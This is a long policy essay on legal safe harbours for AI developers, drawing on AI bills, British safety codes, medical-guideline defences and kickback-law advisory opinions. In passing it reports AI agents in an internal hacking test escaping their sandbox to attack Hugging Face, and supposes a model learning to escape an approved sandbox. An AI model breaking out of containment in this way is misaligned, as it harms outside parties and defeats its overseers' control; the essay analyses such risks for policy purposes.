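The developer must update these documents within 30 days of finding a serious new type of failure. If it is late, it loses its immunity only for later harm that the delay caused. The rule is sensible for honest developers, because they lose no immunity if a missed deadline hurts nobody. It also gives developers a reason to quickly publish any flaw they find.

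However, the bill has its own standard that changes with industry practice. A model card must be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers", so a thin one is enough if the peers all publish thin ones.

### Copying these shields into a criminal statute

If Congress added one of these provisions to a law that could send executives to prison, the provision's effect would depend on the level of fault the offence requires. SB 3444 and the RISE Act both withdraw protection from reckless developers. If the offence itself requires recklessness, a prosecutor who proves the offence has also proved that the protection doesn't apply, so adding the provision changes nothing.

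The shield would matter for an offence that requires less proof of fault, such as the developer clause in the Hawley–Murphy bill, which covers a company that "should have known" its agent could hack. Prosecutors would then have to prove more than negligence, but only against companies that had published the right documents. A company that made the same honest mistake and published nothing could still be convicted. That may be justified as a way to get companies to publish, but it makes criminal liability depend on a company's paperwork as well as its engineering.

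Removing the recklessness exception would be far worse. Under a provision like SB 3444 without the exception, the reckless leader in the earlier worked example could write an undemanding protocol, follow it and release the model with almost no fear of conviction. He would have much more reason to do this to avoid prison than to avoid a $200,000 penalty in Texas, which a frontier developer would barely notice.

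A criminal version would also have to cover individuals expressly. SB 3444 protects a "developer", meaning a person or organisation that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A court might decide that a chief executive who only approved the model's release isn't a developer. In *Dotterweich*, Justice Frankfurter read the supplier's guaranty as protecting a company's officers too, but an executive facing prison shouldn't have to depend on a similar reading. SB 3444 uses the words "held liable" without adding "civil", so a defendant might try to raise it against an Illinois criminal charge, but it couldn't stop a federal prosecution for hacking.

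However, a criminal safe harbour is easier to justify than a civil one in one respect. Civil immunity takes compensation away from victims, like the patient in the RISE Act example, but immunity from prosecution alone does not, so a legislature can grant it more generously.

### Private certifiers

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy researcher who has advised the White House, proposes that a government commission should license private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers could choose whether to join. The private bodies would publish technical standards for safety and security, and audit participating developers once a year. A certified developer would be immune from tort claims (civil claims for harm) when someone else misused its model.

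Ball's main argument is that courts would otherwise write the first AI safety standards by accident. Judges and juries have no particular expertise in AI, most cases settle before anyone establishes the facts, and the few that reach trial depend on details peculiar to them. He also thinks it makes no sense to hold a developer responsible for everything people do with a general-purpose technology, just as it would make no sense to sue a telephone company because a fraudster made a call. He imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence and starts selling it. Ball argues that nobody would keep selling the water for long if the seller had to pay for every harm the drinkers later did with their intelligence.

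Ball's analogies concern misuse by customers. He accepts that a developer should probably be liable if its own model escapes from a test and harms strangers, so his certificate wouldn't have protected OpenAI from liability for the Hugging Face attack. The post *Putting private governance into action* describes a wider version, in which certification protects a developer from all tort liability in the state.

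Certifiers may lower their standards to win customers, because developers choose their certifier and presumably pay it. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before 2008, when banks paid them to rate mortgage securities and many of the top ratings proved worthless.

Ball proposes several safeguards against this. The commission would license only technically credible bodies independent of the industry, periodically audit them and decide whether to renew their licences. It could revoke the licence of a certifier that behaved negligently, for example by ignoring violations. That would end the protection of every developer the certifier had approved, so developers would have some reason to avoid lax certifiers. A certifier could also withdraw a single developer's protection, and developers that were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent would have no protection.

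The threat of revocation works only if revocation is likely enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that satisfying a strict certifier costs a developer 10, satisfying a lax one costs 2, and losing the shield would cost 50. The developer saves 8 by choosing the lax certifier, so it will choose the strict one only if it thinks the commission has more than a 16% chance of catching the lax one. The commission would therefore need enough expertise to recognise poor safety standards before a disaster reveals them, but one of the reasons for using private certifiers is that governments lack that expertise.

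Making certifiers post a large bond, which they would lose if they were negligent, would strengthen the incentive to take care. So would limiting the immunity for the largest harms. Ball suggests an optional threshold, such as $500 million of damage, above which the developer would have only a presumption of reasonable care or no protection. SB 3444 does the opposite, protecting developers only when the harm is very large.

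An article in The Dispatch objects that the plan works only if the courts stay unpredictable, because a developer has little reason to join unless it fears lawsuits it can't foresee. This is true, and developers might leave if the courts became more lenient. But this is less of a problem for a criminal version of the plan, because executives will accept a lot of auditing to avoid even a small chance of prison.

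Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, supports the general idea but doubts how well it suits transformative AI and work done under tight security. The July attack strengthens this doubt because it came from an internal test rather than a product customers were using. An annual audit is also slow for this industry. Ball notes that developers already update their models almost weekly, so dozens of versions could appear between audits.

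### Codes of practice in British criminal law

British prosecutors have used official standards in criminal cases for half a century. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 lets the national safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, approve codes of practice with a minister's consent. Section 17 gives these codes an unusual role in a trial.

Suppose a hotel's water system could spread legionnaires' disease. The approved code on legionella calls for, among other things, a written scheme for controlling the bacteria. The hotel commits no offence merely by ignoring the code. But if prosecutors charge it with failing to protect its guests and show that it had no such scheme, the court must treat the relevant part of the charge as proved unless the hotel shows that it met its duty in some other way. It could do so, for example, by showing that its engineers had installed a better system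 than the code describes.

The Act doesn't make following the code a complete defence, but the regulator says that anyone who follows a code's advice will be doing enough to comply with the law on the specific matters the code covers. This safe harbour is narrow, so the hotel can rely on the legionella code for its pipes but not for its fire exits.

This design would suit AI better than the American provisions. A regulator writes the code, so the company isn't judged by a standard it wrote itself. A developer with a better method can use it, but may have to defend it in court. And a company can't use its compliance with one part of a code to excuse a danger the code doesn't cover. In the July case, for instance, a perfect record of testing for biological risks would not have given a court any evidence about the sandbox.

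The drawback is that a developer who departs from the code must prove that their own method was good enough, which is hard if no one else has tried it. Individuals can go to prison for up to two years under the 1974 Act, so this burden can also fall on a person rather than a company.

The United States couldn't copy section 17 exactly. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because the judge had told the jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their acts. The jury might have thought the accused had to disprove intent, which was an element of the crime. A rule that made the court treat an element as proved would probably fail for the same reason. Congress could instead let a jury treat a breach of the code as evidence of recklessness or negligence. That would give a careful developer more room to depart from the code.

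### Are AI standards good enough?

A standard can support a criminal defence only if two competent people would usually agree on whether a company had met it. The NIST framework wasn't written for this purpose. It is voluntary and describes outcomes that an organisation should aim for under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. For example, the organisation should have evaluated and documented the security of its system, and decided whether development or deployment should go ahead. The framework expressly leaves the organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable.

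Suppose two developers test hacking models. One disconnects the computers from every outside network. The other writes a careful memo on why the risk is acceptable, then leaves a link through another company's software, as OpenAI did. Both can plausibly claim to follow the framework, because both have evaluated the danger, documented it and made a decision. The framework is useful advice for a manager who wants to run a safe company, but as a legal defence it would mostly reward developers for documenting the risk rather than reducing it.

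The NIST supplement on generative AI is more specific, with 12 categories of risk and more than 200 suggested actions, but NIST doesn't expect every organisation to follow all of them. The Texas Act requires only substantial compliance and doesn't define it. It refers to the "most recent version" to keep the standard current, but doesn't specify whether this means the most recent at the time of release or at the time of trial. A company can also choose another recognised framework if it finds the supplement inconvenient.

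NIST published the supplement in July 2024, two years before the agents attacked Hugging Face. In early 2026 it began an initiative on standards for AI agents, including their security and how they identify themselves to other systems. These standards could be much more useful in court if they contain requirements that an outsider can check. But a developer can't rely on a planned standard, and the models may have changed again by the time NIST finishes it.

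The White House accord of September 2026 comes closer to the right subject. Six companies agreed to control whether their models hack or access systems in unintended ways, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company is to have internal controls, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee it all.

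In December the companies agreed on 31 December 2026 as the deadline for forming the internal team, hiring the auditor and announcing a timetable for the technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold the board committee's meeting by the same day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

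The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. Its text says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. If Congress did so now and made compliance a defence, each company would in effect choose the terms of its own defence, because each sets its own minimum standards. An auditor can confirm that a company's controls work as intended, but those controls may still be inadequate. The audits would be much more valuable if the companies first agreed on common minimum standards and published them, and the accord commits them to meeting regularly to work on standards.

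Even without a new law, a prosecutor could cite the accord at trial. The prosecutor could argue that a company consciously disregarded a known risk if it had publicly promised to prevent unintended hacking and then ignored its own auditor's warning.

Some parts of AI safety are probably ready for stricter standards. A code could require that before any hacking test with lowered guardrails, two named people confirm that the test computers have no route to the internet, or that a named executive has approved the route in writing. A court could easily decide whether a developer had done this. Such a check might well have caught Anthropic's misconfigured test environments. Other questions, such as how much help with biology a public model may give, are far from ready for such standards. For now, a legislature could give legal effect to codes on containment and security, matter by matter as in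 Britain, and judge decisions to release a model under the ordinary fault requirement.

Nobody has measured how a standards defence changes the behaviour of AI developers, and the best evidence on such defences comes from medicine.

### Liability regardless of industry practice

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, would give developers no protection for following a standard. It declares the development of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity, a legal category that traditionally includes blasting with explosives. A developer would have to pay for any catastrophic harm that its model caused, even if it had been careful and followed industry practice. The developer couldn't argue that the model had acted autonomously or contrary to its design.

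The bill's threshold is almost the same as that of SB 3444, the Illinois bill. But if a developer followed its published protocol and its model still helped a terrorist kill 100 people, SB 3444 would shield it from liability, while the institute's bill could hold it fully liable. The institute's definition also includes serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and it combines deaths from all of a developer's models over twelve months.

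The institute argues that the developers who profit from the models should bear the cost of harm on this scale, because reasonable care can't eliminate the danger and no victim could absorb the harm or insure against it. Businesses that merely use a model would be exempt, and developers couldn't pass their liability to them by contract.

Strict liability avoids the overdeterrence in Craswell and Calfee's railway example. There, the railway took too much care because the amount it had to pay jumped when it crossed an uncertain legal line. Under strict liability, the railway always pays for the damage, so extra care no longer gives it a chance of avoiding payment. In their formula, F(x) is 1 at every level of care and F′(x) is 0, so the whole expression equals zero and the railway chooses the best level of care without a safe harbour.

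The model bill wouldn't achieve this result exactly. Its threshold creates a new jump in liability, because a developer would be strictly liable after a hundred deaths in a year but not after ninety-nine. A developer also can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, so it may still take too little care. And if the public gets most of a model's benefit while the developer pays for all of the harm, the developer may hold back a model that would do far more good than harm.

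The bill contains no criminal penalties, so a legislature could pair it with criminal laws that set a minimum mental-state requirement or give a defence to developers who follow a recognised standard. A careful executive's own money might still be at risk, because the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who controls the company through day-to-day authority over training or release. The definition exempts passive investors and ordinary board members but may cover a hands-on chief executive.

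## Clinical guidelines as a legal defence for doctors

American doctors are in much the same position as the railway in Craswell and Calfee's model. A patient who sues for malpractice must show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, and courts usually work out that standard afterwards from expert testimony. GAO's *Medical Malpractice* (1993), a report by Congress's auditors, points out that a doctor therefore doesn't know the exact legal standard while treating the patient. Many doctors respond with defensive medicine, meaning tests, consultations and treatments they order mainly to protect themselves against lawsuits.

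Few defensive tests are useless, so it is hard to decide how many are too many. GAO cites researchers who examined 1,500 skull X-rays of patients with suspected head injuries. Doctors could have skipped 435 of them by X-raying only patients with certain symptoms, but they would have missed one fracture. A doctor who could be sued for missing a fracture, and who doesn't pay for the X-rays, will probably X-ray every such patient.

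### What happens when patients can't sue

The American Medical Association estimated that defensive medicine cost $15 billion in 1989. GAO thought its effect was impossible to quantify, because fear of a lawsuit is only one of several reasons a doctor might order a test. To measure it, researchers needed two groups of similar patients, only one of which could sue.

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied the US military's health system, where only some patients can sue over negligent treatment. Patients on active duty can't sue over treatment in a military hospital, but family members and retired service members treated there can. Any of these patients can sue over treatment in a civilian hospital.

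Military hospitals might treat everyone less intensively, so comparing active-duty patients in military and civilian hospitals wouldn't isolate the effect of liability. Frakes and Gruber removed this difference by using patients who can always sue, such as family members, as a comparison group. Suppose, with invented figures, that treating a family member costs 100 in a civilian hospital and 97 in a military one, while treating an active-duty patient costs 100 and 92. Liability can't explain the gap of 3 for family members, so it accounts for only 5 of the gap of 8 for active-duty patients. Frakes and Gruber also studied closures of military hospitals, which moved many active-duty patients to places where they could sue.

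Both methods gave about the same answer. NBER's summary of the study, *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), reports that active-duty patients who couldn't sue received about 5% less inpatient care. Diagnostic testing fell by 22%. The researchers found no evidence that these patients did worse, but didn't consider this conclusive. Military doctors are more likely to be on a salary, and active-duty patients are unusually healthy, so the figures may not hold for other hospitals. In an interview, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, the researchers concluded that defensive medicine is real but has a limited effect on American health spending.

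The 5% came from complete immunity, which protected negligent doctors as well as careful ones. A guideline defence protects only doctors who followed a guideline, so it would probably save much less.

### Maine's experiment

Maine tried such a defence in the 1990s. Under its Medical Liability Demonstration Project, committees made up mostly of doctors chose guidelines in four specialties, and the state's licensing boards adopted them as regulations. Smith (2011), in *Maine’s Medical Liability Demonstration Project*, counts 19 guidelines, though other accounts give 20 or 22. Smith was a senior official of the Maine Medical Association, which backed the project. The guidelines covered:

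- anaesthesia (4): record-keeping, monitoring, care after surgery and tests before it
- emergency medicine (2): neck X-rays and transfers between hospitals
- obstetrics and gynaecology (9): including caesareans, fetal distress and premature labour
- radiology (4): including mammograms and ultrasound scans of the fetus

The neck X-ray guideline is the best example of how this could reduce overdeterrence. When an ambulance brought in a crash victim strapped to a board, doctors would usually order a full set of neck X-rays, whatever their examination showed. Studies had shown that a conscious patient with no neck pain and no signs of nerve damage almost never has a broken neck. The guideline specified which patients needed X-rays, so a doctor could skip them for everyone else without fearing a lawsuit. Similarly, one anaesthetist told GAO that without the guideline on tests before surgery, he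 would have run unnecessary tests that surgeons asked for.

The Maine Legislature's *An Act to Establish the Rural Medical Access Program* (1990), which created the project, allowed only the doctor or the doctor's employer to bring a guideline into a case. A doctor who did so had to prove that she had followed it, and the patient could dispute this. But if she had ignored the guideline, the patient couldn't use that against her unless she raised the guideline first. Under British safety codes, by contrast, prosecutors can use a company's departure from the code against the company.

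The defence became available to doctors in a specialty only if at least half of them joined the scheme, and GAO reports that between 87% and 92% did. They joined even though a leading malpractice insurer had sent them its lawyers' doubts, including one lawyer's warning of "check-list litigation".

The defence was available from 1992, but Smith reports that in eight years no doctor relied on it in a Maine court. *Medical Malpractice*, Mello and Kachalia's 2016 review for the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, mentions one claim from the first five years in which a doctor invoked a guideline. Presumably that claim never reached a courtroom. Maine let the project expire by 2000.

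The guidelines covered very little of what doctors do, 1% to 2% of cases by Smith's rough estimate and 3% to 4% of medical practice according to Mello and Kachalia. Defence lawyers were also reluctant to use the defence, because they preferred to show the jury a thoughtful doctor doing her best in difficult circumstances rather than one working through a checklist, and they didn't want to be the first to test a new statute. Smith had told an interviewer in 1995 that the lawyer and the insurance company, not the doctor, would decide whether to use it.

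### What evaluators could detect in Maine

A defence can have an effect even if no doctor invokes it. Patients' lawyers might drop hopeless claims, or doctors might stop worrying about being sued and order fewer tests. Evaluators looked for both effects.

Maine's project covered too few doctors to show whether the number of claims had changed, since any one doctor is rarely sued. The state's insurance superintendent had predicted a 0.5% saving on malpractice premiums, but his office later couldn't determine whether there had been any. GAO couldn't measure the effect on defensive medicine either, because it had no figures for how often doctors had ordered the relevant procedures before the project, and Maine's regulations and insurance coverage had changed at the same time.

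The Frakes and Gruber result suggests that the effect may have been small. If complete immunity saves 5% of spending and the guidelines covered 4% of medical practice, the saving would be about 0.2%. The true figure could be higher, since the committees deliberately chose some areas where doctors ordered too many tests, but it would still be very hard to detect.

The most informative evaluation compared obstetricians in Maine with their own earlier practice and with obstetricians in Vermont and New Hampshire. Caesarean rates fell among the doctors who had joined the project, but they fell by as much or more in the comparison groups. Participating doctors' handling of fetal distress improved significantly more than that of the comparison groups, and they also kept better records of having followed the guidelines, but nobody evaluated whether the babies were healthier.

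Only 38% of the Maine doctors surveyed thought the project had reduced the risk of malpractice claims, and 25% thought it had reduced defensive medicine. One in five had changed how they practised. Many of the others said they were already following the guidelines, so the project could only have reassured them.

This is weak evidence against guideline defences in general, because Maine tested a very small one. Florida's was even smaller. It covered only caesareans, and only 20% of obstetricians joined.

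### The Oregon claims

A broader defence might have done more. Kachalia and colleagues (2014), in *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety*, examined whether a guideline defence would have changed the results of Oregon malpractice claims that had already ended. Becker's ASC's *Medical Malpractice Safe Harbor Better for Patient Safety Than Physician Liability* dates the claims to between 2002 and 2009. The hypothetical defence was far broader than Maine's, since it covered every guideline in the National Guideline Clearinghouse, a national database.

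It would still have made almost no difference. The study's abstract reports a changed outcome in 1% of 266 claims, and Mello and Kachalia report less than 1% of a sample of 907 claims. Both figures are consistent with the three claims that Healthcare Dive mentions. The table uses the larger sample, and most of its counts are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| | Share | Claims |
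|---|---|---|
| Sample | All | 907 |
| A guideline applied to the case | About 15% of the sample | 136 |
| The doctor had followed it | Half of those | 68 |
| The defence would have changed the result | Under 1% of the sample | 3 |
| The doctor hadn't followed it, and doing so might have avoided the injury | About 4.5% of the sample | 41 |

A guideline defence helps a doctor only if a guideline exists, fits the case and was followed. In Oregon, more than 90% of the claims didn't meet all three conditions. Most doctors in the remaining claims didn't need the defence, because doctors who had followed a guideline tended to win anyway. Courts already let expert witnesses discuss guidelines, so making guidelines a formal defence adds little.

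The last two rows also explain the paper's title. For every claim that the defence would have turned in the doctor's favour, following the guideline might have prevented about fourteen injuries. In one case, a patient at high risk of blood clots should have received preventive medication. AHRQ's *Improving Communication*, a summary by the federal health research agency that paid for the study, estimates that a safe harbour in Oregon would save only 5% of annual liability costs.

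But the gain in safety is only a possibility. As Mello and Kachalia point out, the study doesn't show that legal protection would make doctors follow guidelines more often. Maine's obstetricians followed the guideline on fetal distress more often, but not the other guidelines the evaluators checked.

Counting the claims whose results change could also miss the main benefit of a safe harbour. A doctor who orders a needless X-ray usually isn't sued, so she doesn't appear in a sample of claims. If a clear guideline reassures her, defensive medicine falls even though no verdict changes. The Oregon study can't rule this out, but the best evidence for it is that a minority of Maine doctors thought it had happened.

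### How often would a guideline protect an AI developer?

Nobody has done a similar study for AI, but the share of incidents that a guideline covers is probably well below Oregon's 15%. By 1993 doctors had written more than 1,300 guidelines, mostly for problems they see often. AI has far fewer standards, and many are so vague that it is hard to tell whether a developer followed them. A new model's most dangerous ability may also be one that no earlier model had, in which case nobody could have written a guideline for it yet. Existing guidelines can also go out of date quickly. Maine's obstetricians had to update theirs within about two years, even though childbirth changes much more slowly than AI.

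Frontier developers should find it easier than doctors to follow guidelines, because they release few models and can pay people to check each one, whereas a doctor sees patients all day. But if developers followed nine out of ten applicable guidelines instead of half, the share of incidents in which they could use the defence would rise only from 7.5% to 13.5% at Oregon's coverage, because most incidents would still have no applicable guideline.

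The careful leader in the earlier worked example put her chance of conviction at 3% and would release her model only if that chance fell below 2%. If guidelines covered 15% of this risk and removed that part completely, her chance would fall to 2.55%, and she still wouldn't release the model. The guidelines would have to cover more than a third of her risk to change her mind.

Guidelines could cover a much larger share of cases for a few repetitive tasks. Companies repeatedly run hacking tests in similar sandboxes, so a guideline on containment would fit many of these tests, much as the neck X-ray guideline fitted most crash victims.

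Some of Maine's guidelines also told doctors what they could safely leave out, which AI standards mostly don't do for developers. A standard that only lists tests to run may protect a developer who runs them, but it gives her no reason to stop there. An AI version of the neck X-ray rule might specify that a developer needn't repeat every biological weapons test after a minor update to a model's writing style. Researchers would first have to show that skipping the tests is safe, as they did for neck X-rays.

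Hardly anyone used this defence in medicine, so there is little evidence on whether reckless people would exploit it. Mello and Kachalia mention a prediction that medical societies would weaken their guidelines once doctors could use them in court. Maine reduced this risk by adopting most of its guidelines from national societies, which had written them for doctors across the country. That wouldn't work as well for frontier AI, because the few companies with enough expertise to write a standard would benefit from a weak one.

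### Malpractice suits and criminal trials

Malpractice claims are civil, and an insurer usually pays. Doctors in the military study changed their behaviour without facing prison, so executives who do face it might react more strongly. But executives might also react less strongly, because delaying a model loses sales, whereas a doctor can order an extra scan at someone else's expense. The 5% figure could therefore be too low or too high for AI, so it can't serve as an estimate of overdeterrence there.

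Maine's lack of cases is also a poor guide to how often executives would use a similar defence. A malpractice insurer risks only money and may reasonably prefer a familiar argument to an untested statute, whereas an executive facing prison would want her lawyer to try every available defence.

Like the shields in the American AI bills, a guideline defence for AI developers would matter mainly for offences that require less than recklessness. For those offences, it could change more verdicts than it would have for doctors in Oregon. Doctors who followed guidelines usually won anyway, partly because malpractice law largely judges them by what other doctors do. After *The T.J. Hooper*, AI developers can't rely on common practice in the same way.

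## US health-care kickback law: listed safe harbours and advance opinions

Maine's guidelines protected doctors only from civil claims, but the US health-care kickback law has safe harbours from a crime punishable by prison. A government office maintains the list of safe harbours and, for a fee, tells people in advance whether it would take action against them for what they plan to do.

Suppose a laboratory pays a doctor $50 for each blood sample she sends it, and Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, pays for the tests. The payment gives the doctor a reason to order tests her patients don't need, at the taxpayer's expense. Under the Anti-Kickback Statute of 1972, both the laboratory and the doctor have committed a felony. The maximum penalty is now ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine.

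The statute covers much more than cash for blood samples. U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare § 1320a–7b* prohibits "any remuneration", in cash or in kind, given to induce someone to refer a patient, or to buy, order or recommend anything a federal health programme pays for. If a hospital hires a surgeon to run its operating theatres and she also brings it patients, whether her salary is a crime depends largely on why the hospital pays it.

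### Why proof of intent didn't end the fear

Prosecutors must prove that the accused acted "knowingly and willfully", which is harder than proving recklessness. But in *United States v. Greber* (1985), an appeals court made the offence easier to prove. Greber, a cardiologist, owned a company that paid doctors who sent it patients for heart monitoring. He said the payments were for helping to interpret the results. The court held that he was guilty if even one purpose of the payments was to induce referrals, even if the doctors also did real work for the money. The American Bar Association lists ten federal appeals courts that now follow this rule.

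Courts also disagreed about how much the accused had to know about the law. In 1995 one appeals court required proof that the defendant knew of the ban on paying for referrals and meant to disobey it, while others required less. Blair (1999) complained in *The "Knowingly and Willfully" Continuum* that the dispute was hampering the efficient delivery of health care. In 2010 Congress specified that defendants need not know about the statute or specifically intend to violate it. According to the American Bar Association, the government must still prove that the defendant intended to break the law, though not necessarily this statute.

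An executive who honestly believes a payment is lawful is therefore innocent. But nearly every hospital hopes the doctors it works with will send it patients, and a jury has to decide whether that hope was one of the hospital's reasons for paying the doctors. A violation can also lead to civil penalties and exclusion from the federal health programmes. So even a fault requirement stricter than recklessness can leave careful people worried if their lawful motives look much like guilty ones.

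In 1987 Congress told the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to list payment practices that would not be offences even if they might induce referrals. It was responding to concerns that the statute covered some "relatively innocuous" arrangements. The department's inspector general, whose office investigates health-care fraud, writes the list. The first ten harbours appeared in July 1991, after HHS had considered 754 public comments. They covered practices such as renting office space, hiring people for services and giving discounts.

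### One harbour, condition by condition

Congress has also written some exceptions into the statute itself. One of them lets hospitals and similar organisations offer mental health programmes to doctors. Free counselling is worth money, and the doctors who receive it may refer patients to the hospital, so without an exception a hospital might worry about offering it. The hospital must have a formal medical staff and meet all these conditions:

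| Condition | What the hospital must do | What the condition helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Provide counselling, mental health services, suicide prevention or an addiction programme | Golf weekends |
| Main purpose | Aim mainly to prevent suicide, improve doctors' mental health and resilience, or train them in how to do so | Using counselling as a pretext |
| Written policy | Get its board to approve, before the programme starts, a description of the content, evidence, cost, staff and method of evaluation | Inventing a justification later |
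| Open offer | Offer the programme to every doctor and clinician practising in its area, on the same terms | Rewarding only those who send patients |
| Quality | Use an evidence-based programme and a qualified health professional | Sham treatment |
| No link to referrals | Never make the programme or its value depend on the business a doctor brings | Payment by results |

The department can add further conditions by regulation.

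The open offer is probably the best safeguard. A hospital gains little from a bribe that also goes to doctors who send their patients to a rival, and a corrupt hospital can't meet this condition with paperwork alone. The written policy is much easier to fake. Requiring one could also deny protection to an honest hospital that starts counselling its staff the morning after a colleague's suicide, before the board has met to approve a policy. A safe harbour for AI developers would work better if most of its conditions, like the open offer, made the dangerous conduct pointless or impossible, for example by requiring hacking tests to be disconnected from the internet.

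Detailed conditions can also exclude harmless business for decades. The harbour for personal services used to require the contract to set total pay in advance. A hospital that paid a specialist by the hour and called her in only when needed could not meet this condition, because nobody could know how many hours she would work. National Law Review's *What to Expect, Part III* (2021) describes how the department relaxed this rule, along with the rules for part-time work. The change took effect in January 2021, almost thirty years after the first list.

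### Arrangements outside every harbour

A hospital that misses one condition loses the safe harbour's protection, but it has not necessarily broken the law. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare and State Health Care Programs* (2020) says that compliance with a harbour is voluntary. Prosecutors must still prove the whole offence, including intent, from all the facts. This approach is more lenient than the British rule on safety codes, which shifts the burden of proof to a company that departs from them.

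Congress made a related civil law harsher. That law covers doctors who refer patients to businesses in which they have a financial interest. It imposes strict liability, so an arrangement it covers must fit an exception exactly, and even a small mistake can mean repaying Medicare. An AI law designed this way would make every new testing method illegal until a regulator listed it.

The gentler design leaves the legality of many arrangements uncertain. An arrangement that meets five of six conditions looks less suspicious than one that meets none, but it gets no protection from the safe harbour. A cautious hospital can redesign the arrangement, abandon it, or go ahead and rely on a jury to believe its account of its motives. The safe harbours remove the railway's problem from Craswell and Calfee's model only for people who can meet every condition.

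### Asking for an opinion in advance

Since 1996 Congress has let people whose arrangements fall outside the safe harbours ask the inspector general for an advisory opinion on them. Asking is voluntary, unlike product certification, and prosecutors can't use a person's failure to ask as evidence of guilty intent.

Only someone who is taking part in an arrangement, or plans to, can request an advisory opinion on it. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Opinions FAQs* rules out requests about hypothetical cases, model contracts or a competitor's business. The applicant must name the parties, describe the facts in detail and supply the documents. For a company, the chief executive or a comparable officer must certify that the description is true and complete, and lying can be a crime.

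Advance opinions are a good way to separate careful people from reckless ones. A careful applicant loses little by describing her plans, but a reckless one must either reveal the facts that would lead to a refusal or hide them, which would make the opinion worthless and might add another offence. An AI leader who had skipped the safety tests, for example, would have to admit it or lie when applying.

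A favourable opinion binds only the department and the people who asked for it. It protects those people from the inspector general's administrative sanctions as long as they do what they described. It does not formally bind the Justice Department, which brings criminal prosecutions, but prosecutors would struggle to prove wilfulness against somebody who had disclosed everything and followed the opinion.

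The office publishes its opinions without the parties' names, so other hospitals can learn how it reasons. But those hospitals can't rely on the opinions or use them as evidence of their own innocence. An AI regulator might do better to let companies with the same test set-up rely on a published opinion if they could show that the relevant facts matched.

An unfavourable opinion means only that the office sees too much risk to promise immunity. It doesn't prohibit the arrangement or declare it illegal, because the office doesn't give opinions on intent. But an executive who goes ahead after an unfavourable opinion will find it harder to persuade a jury that she thought the payment was harmless. Applicants can avoid this by withdrawing before the office issues its opinion, although they must pay the fees incurred by then.

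The office can't decide whether a price is fair market value. This is a serious gap because many harbours require a fair price. A hospital can learn that its contract would be acceptable if the surgeon's pay is fair, but the office can't tell it whether her pay is fair.

Simple requests cost between $5,000 and $8,000, and complex ones about $10,000 or more. The office usually issues about one or two dozen opinions a year, which is very few for an industry as large as American health care. It has up to 10 days for an initial review, then 60 days from formal acceptance to issue the opinion. But eCFR's *Issuance of a formal advisory opinion* lists four events that pause the 60-day period: the cost reaches a limit the applicant has set, the office asks for more information, it waits for payment, or it needs outside expert advice. If the applicant takes 30 days to find some documents and an expert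 takes 45, the process lasts up to 145 days. In that time, an AI developer that updated its model every week would have changed it about twenty times.

### Relying on an official statement

Someone without an advisory opinion may still have the general defence in section 2.04(3) of the *Model Penal Code*, which covers reasonable reliance on an official statement of the law that turns out to be wrong. The statement can be in a statute, a court decision, an administrative order or permission, or an official interpretation by the body responsible for administering or enforcing the law. A private lawyer's advice doesn't count.

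Federal courts accept a similar argument. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), prosecutors charged a company with discharging waste into a river without a permit. The Army Corps of Engineers had long interpreted the law as covering only waste that obstructed navigation. The Supreme Court held that the company should have been allowed to show that the Corps had misled it.

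A favourable advisory opinion fits this defence only partly. An opinion that a contract meets a listed harbour is an official interpretation of the law. If the inspector general instead concludes that a contract falls outside every harbour but carries little risk, he promises not to impose sanctions without saying that the contract is lawful. A developer with the same kind of promise from an AI regulator might have trouble using it against a prosecutor in another department. Congress could avoid the problem by making the regulator's approval a complete defence to the crime if the applicant disclosed every material fact.

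The defence also depends on the facts staying the same. The inspector general can modify or end an opinion if medical science changes, or if the arrangement works differently than he expected. He won't act against the applicant for what she did in good faith before then, as long as she disclosed everything and stops promptly when told. AI developers would need this protection even more, because a model may learn to escape from a sandbox the regulator approved six months earlier. A developer who reports the escape and stops the tests shouldn't lose her defence for the earlier ones.

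### Evidence that the chill persisted

When the department asked for ideas about reform in 2018, the safe harbours had existed for 27 years and the advance opinions for about 20. Hospitals and doctors still complained that the statute discouraged coordinated care. A hospital might want to give a family doctor software for tracking patients after they go home, but because the doctor also decides where to send her next patient, the gift could look like a payment for referrals. The department accepted that the statute was so broad that it might be discouraging arrangements that would benefit patients.

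This evidence doesn't measure overdeterrence. The complaints came largely from organisations that would gain from looser rules, and the department didn't count abandoned projects. But the inspector general's job is to catch kickbacks, so his decision to widen the safe harbours is stronger evidence of overdeterrence than a hospital's complaint.

The department's new rules, published in December 2020, created harbours for coordinated care, for support that helps patients manage their own treatment, and for cybersecurity. The cybersecurity harbour can protect a hospital that gives security software to a small clinic, for example. The department barred drug manufacturers, laboratory companies and some other businesses from the main coordinated-care harbours because it thought they posed a higher risk of fraud and were less central to patients' care.

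Hospitals and doctors who accept more financial risk face fewer restrictions under these rules. If a group of doctors receives a fixed sum for all of a patient's care, it loses money on every unnecessary test, so it has little reason to pay for referrals that lead to more of them. The group may provide too little care, which is why the department kept some safeguards. An AI law could similarly require less paperwork from developers that had to pay for any harm they caused, although no developer could pay for the worst disasters.

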